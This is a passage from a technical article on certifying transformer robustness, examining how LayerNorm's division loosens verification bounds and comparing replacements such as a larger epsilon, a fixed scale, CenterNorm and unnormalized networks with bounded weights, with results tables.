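| | none | 83.0 | 0.447 | 0.6 | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | standard | 82.5 | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.017% |
| | centring only | 83.5 | 0.315 | 0.6 | 50% |
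| | none | 83.5 | 0.306 | 0.6 | 50% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because the scale of the embeddings is arbitrary in the standard networks, which normalize them before any other operation. This probably explains why distances between words in those networks are about 15 times as large on Yelp and 24 times as large on SST. Measured by share, removing the division improved the certificates by a factor of about 370 to 2,900. The share understates all the certificates somewhat, because the nearest harmful point in the ball need not be a word.

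Accuracy fell only slightly. The half-point drop on Yelp, which has 38,000 test examples, is probably more than sampling noise, but the one-point drop on SST, which has 1,821, could be noise. However, these networks had at most three layers and used vectors of 256 numbers. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because no method could verify them tightly.

The bounds are also loose for reasons other than the division. In networks that centre but don't divide, the certified share on Yelp still fell from 48 per cent at one layer to 7 per cent at three, and intervals alone gave a radius of 0.0003 at one layer and less than a billionth at three.

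### Zonotopes and the cap on each coordinate

A zonotope describes a set of vectors as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Coordinates that share a factor change together. If a = 1 + α and b = 1 − α, a zonotope gives a + b = 2 exactly, while separate intervals for a and b allow any sum from 0 to 4.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer version, with products of factors and equations that the factors must satisfy. It proves that an attention head keeps behaving the same way when the embeddings change slightly, for example that the token with the largest attention weight stays the same. Products of activations remain exact in this representation, but division doesn't, because it isn't a polynomial. The model keeps the standard LayerNorm, so the proof approximates it by its first-order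 expansion around the nominal input. New factors, independent of all others, represent the remaining error. This error grows with the square of the perturbation and shrinks as the standard deviation grows, so a valid bound on it needs a lower bound on the standard deviation over the whole set.

They also intersect the result with a cap that holds for every input. Let z be LayerNorm's output before the learned parameters. Its coordinates sum to zero, so coordinate k is minus the sum of the others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

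z_k² ≤ (d − 1)·(d − z_k²)

which rearranges to |z_k| ≤ √(d − 1). The derivation uses only the fact that the squares sum to at most d, so it also holds for ε > 0. After the learned scale, the range of output k has a width of at most 2·|γ_k|·√(d − 1), whatever happened in earlier layers.

An ablation on small synthetic models shows when the cap helps. The next table gives the average width of the output bounds for several perturbation radii. The softmax constraint requires attention weights to sum to 1.

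| Constraints used | Radius 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | 11.5 | 197 | 4,481 |
| LayerNorm cap | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| softmax constraint | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32 | 656 |
| both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The cap has no effect on the bounds at the smallest radius but keeps them from exploding at the larger ones. However, the synthetic models have d = 8, for which the cap alone gives a width of 5.3 times |γ|, so a width of 7 or 8 probably reflects little beyond the cap. The cap is weaker in larger models. For d = 768, each coordinate may reach 27.7, and the resulting box contains vectors 27.7 times as long as any LayerNorm can produce. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) similarly uses the fact that softmax outputs sum to 1 to tighten linear bounds for networks that read text in images.

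Zhang and colleagues prove their certificates for the first attention layer. In BERT-tiny, a small post-norm model, that layer reads the perturbed embeddings directly, so there is no LayerNorm division to bound. GPT-2 is pre-norm, so the proof has to include one LayerNorm. With every embedding coordinate allowed to change by 0.001, they certify that the most-attended token stays the same in 70.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2 small, and attacks fail to change it in 72.7 per cent. The first division is easy to bound at this radius. If a token's centred vector has an RMS size of 0.2, such a change can't reduce that size by more than about 1 per cent.

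From the second layer on, the guarantee is weaker because the method expands all earlier layers together around the nominal input and estimates the error of that expansion from 30 sampled points, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. At GPT-2's second layer, the method certifies 47.9 per cent and CROWN certifies 0.2 per cent, while attacks leave 78.1 per cent unchanged. The paper attributes the gap between 47.9 and 78.1 per cent mainly to the method keeping only a small part of the Jacobian.

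Zhang and colleagues also give a closed-form bound on the expansion error, obtained by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the product includes a factor of 316 for each LayerNorm, so the factor from the division returns. In a four-layer synthetic model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 per cent of this bound. The true error could lie anywhere between the two, so the existence of a larger valid bound doesn't make the certificates sound by construction, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no false certificate, which is good evidence for those models but not a proof.

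### Starting the proof after the division

Ataei avoids the division by perturbing the tokens after normalization. The certificate covers one attention head, whose normalized input tokens z = LN(x) may each vary in a ball, a box or an ellipsoid around a nominal value. It bounds a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the margin between two candidate next tokens. On every head of GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. In that comparison, neither method had to bound a LayerNorm before the head.

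This leaves open how large a change in the residual stream the certificate covers. The two-point bound supplies the missing step for a single token. Let s be the token's nominal denominator, and suppose the certificate allows a change of RMS size η after the division. It then covers every change of the centred vector before the division with RMS size up to

s·η / (1 + η/2)

For η = 0.1, this is 0.019 if s = 0.2 and 2.0 if s = 21. The learned scale γ turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and Ataei's sets allow ellipsoids. So adding the division is easy when the perturbation is applied directly before the head. When the embeddings are perturbed, a proof first has to bound how far the tokens just before that head can move, and every earlier layer contributes to this movement.

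A ball around z also contains vectors that LayerNorm can't produce. Away from the origin, normalized vectors all have nearly the same length before the learned parameters are applied, but the ball includes longer and shorter ones. The worst case in the ball may therefore be an input that never occurs, which would make the certificate looser than necessary for changes in the stream.

The other omission concerns the final LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies before it scores the next token. Ataei freezes that layer's denominator at its nominal value, which makes the head's contribution to the margin linear in its output. In the real model, changing the tokens also changes the final denominator, through every head and feed-forward layer that writes to the residual stream. If the denominator halves, the same head output contributes twice as much to the margin.

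Changing the denominator of a final RMSNorm can't flip the sign of the complete margin, but it can in GPT-2's final LayerNorm, which has a bias. Freezing that denominator can therefore hide a changed answer. Suppose that at the nominal denominator the stream contributes 2 to the margin and the bias contributes −1, for a margin of 1. If the denominator grows by a factor of 2.5, the stream contributes only 0.8 and the margin becomes −0.2. A head's direct contribution also leaves out the effect of its output through later layers. Ataei's proof covers what one head writes, so a proof about GPT-2's answer would also have to account for the final LayerNorm's bias and changing denominator, and for the later layers.

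### What a replacement layer gives up

A designer wants to limit output size as the division does, but without amplifying small vectors. The table compares the layer with its replacements for γ = 1 and β = 0.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant over all inputs | Largest RMS size of output |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 1 |
| LayerNorm, ε = 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Fixed scale s̄ in place of s(x) | 1/s̄ | no limit |
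| Centring only | 1 | no limit |
| No normalization | 1 | no limit |

Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Among these options, only LayerNorm with a larger ε therefore gives an ordinary attention layer a finite constant over all inputs. The others need either a different kind of attention or a proof that the inputs stay bounded. The centring-only layer was enough for Shi and colleagues because their verifier works in a small ball around one input and bounds the attention inputs as it propagates that ball through the network.

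### A larger ε

Raising ε is the smallest change to the architecture. It lowers the amplification everywhere, keeps the output bounded, and leaves large activations almost unchanged. The next table shows the product bound after 24 pre-norm branches, each with Lipschitz constant 0.1, and the effect on an input of RMS size 1.

| ε | Largest gain of the layer | RMS size of output for input of RMS size 1 | Bound after 24 branches |
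|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 1.000 | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.995 | 17 million |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.953 | 730 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 10 |

A single ε for the whole network is a poor choice because activations in pre-norm models grow with depth. A designer could instead set ε in each layer to one hundredth of the typical mean square there. This changes a typical output by 0.5 per cent and limits amplification to ten times the layer's typical gain. With the average activation sizes measured in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first layer would have ε = 0.0004 and an amplification limit of 50, and the last would have ε = 4.4 and a limit of 0.48.

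The larger ε shrinks the outputs for tokens much smaller than average. A token with a tenth of the typical size comes out of such a layer with an RMS size of 0.71 instead of nearly 1, which will change the model's answers if it relies on small tokens reaching full size. Training with the larger ε lets the network adapt, but it can also undo the change by enlarging the preceding weights, which has the same effect as lowering ε. A certificate would account for the larger weights and remain valid, but it could be no better than before. A designer who raises ε before training therefore also needs to limit the weights.

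### A fixed scale

Another option is to replace s(x) with a constant s̄, such as the average denominator over a data set. This makes the layer affine, so bound propagation passes through it without loss. For γ = 1, the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1/s̄, which is 1 when activations have RMS size 1. Ataei makes this replacement only at the final layer.

Unlike LayerNorm, the fixed-scale layer passes on any change in the length of its input vector. Activations can therefore grow from layer to layer, so a proof about attention has to track their size.

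The main objection is that a certificate for the fixed-scale network does not by itself apply to the original. A bound on the denominator can extend the certificate to the original network. Before the bias, LayerNorm's output is the fixed-scale output multiplied by s̄/s(x). If a proof shows that s(x) stays between 0.9 and 1.2 while s̄ = 1, the factor lies between 0.83 and 1.11, and a margin that holds across this range in every layer also holds in the original network. This requires the same kind of lower bound on activations as before. A designer who deploys the fixed-scale network itself does not need this bound, but may have to train the network further to recover its accuracy.

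### Centring without the division

LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses CenterNorm, a layer that subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and bias. Shi and colleagues had used the same layer in 2020 to make verification easier, apart from details of the scaling. In *LipShift* (2025), Menon, Franco and Günnemann use CenterNorm instead of group normalization, which they found hard to train under a Lipschitz constraint because ε is only about 10⁻⁶. At that value, the division has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000.

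The CenterNorm paper gives the layer a Lipschitz bound of D/(D − 1), where D is the dimension, and treats it as 1 in practice. Its formula for the layer is γ·(I − 11ᵀ/D)x + β. For γ = 1, this is the centring map, whose constant is exactly 1. The bound D/(D − 1) would be exact if the layer also multiplied the centred vector by D/(D − 1). This makes little difference, since the factor is 1.0013 for D = 768 and only 1.03 over 24 such layers. For a learned γ, the paper uses the largest absolute entry of γ as the layer's constant.

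Menon and colleagues trained their network, LipShiFT, to classify small images with a margin large enough for a Lipschitz certificate. In the next table, verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no change of Euclidean length up to 36/255 (about 0.14) alters the predicted class. CertViT is an earlier transformer that computes attention from distances, and CHORD LiResNet is a convolutional network with the same number of parameters as LipShiFT.

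| Data | LipShiFT, clean / verified (%) | CertViT, clean / verified (%) | CHORD LiResNet, clean / verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.6 / 65.2 | 75.1 / 33.1 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.2 / 28.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT at similar clean accuracy, but it is well behind the convolutional network, which, unlike LipShiFT, had extra training images on Tiny ImageNet. These results can't isolate the effect of CenterNorm because LipShiFT also replaces attention with shifting some channels between neighbouring positions, and changes the activation function, feed-forward layers and output layer. The experiment by Shi and colleagues is a better test because only the normalization differed.

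To compute LipShiFT's certificate, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − P during evaluation, where P is the dropout rate, the share of activations that training randomly sets to zero. This is valid only if the deployed network also multiplies its activations by 1 − P. Many implementations, including PyTorch's, instead rescale activations during training and leave them unchanged afterwards, in which case the factor makes the bound too small.

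Removing LayerNorm doesn't always remove the division. LipsFormer's attention compares tokens by the angle between them, so it divides each query and key vector by its length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) notes that the official LipsFormer code sets ε = 0 in this normalization, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. The attention layers would then have the same unbounded sensitivity near the origin, even if CenterNorm avoids it.

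### No normalization, with bounded weights

Newhouse and colleagues removed all normalization, including that of queries and keys, and constrained the weight matrices instead. They changed the residual connections and the attention so that each has a finite Lipschitz constant, then bounded the network's Lipschitz constant by adding and multiplying those of its parts.

To keep the weights limited throughout training, they rely on Muon, an optimizer whose update to a matrix has a norm of at most the learning rate η. Suppose that each step also shrinks the matrix by weight decay λ. A matrix of norm w then has norm at most

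w·(1 − λη) + η

after the step. If w is at most 1/λ, so is the new norm, which means that ordinary weight decay enforces a strict limit of 1/λ. They also propose a method that shrinks mainly the largest singular values of a matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in its principal directions, and leaves the smaller ones almost untouched.

| Network and data | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) |
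|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60 |
| Transformer, 145 million parameters, internet text | below 10 | 21.2 |
| The same, with looser limits on the weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4 |
| Standard baseline of comparable size, internet text | none | 39.4 |

The language model with the bound below 10 is the best case for this approach, since it is of realistic size and its certificate is small enough to use. Its accuracy, the share of next tokens it predicts correctly, is about half the baseline's. At equal accuracy the bound is useless. Twenty-four LayerNorms with ε = 10⁻⁵ contribute a factor of 10⁶⁰, but attention and the weight matrices can produce far larger numbers on their own, so removing the division did not by itself make the product of constants small enough to use.

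On CIFAR-10, an easier problem, a small feed-forward network with a bound of 15.2 reached the same accuracy of about 45 per cent as one with a bound of 7,619, and it kept more of that accuracy under attack. The large loss of accuracy in language models may therefore come partly from their attention layers and depth, and partly from combining the constants in the simplest way. Newhouse and colleagues mention tighter methods but don't use them for their main results.

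Their measurements also suggest that the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline with normalization. Activations that small are far from the worst case the bound describes. Like the averages for normalized networks, though, this measurement comes from ordinary text.
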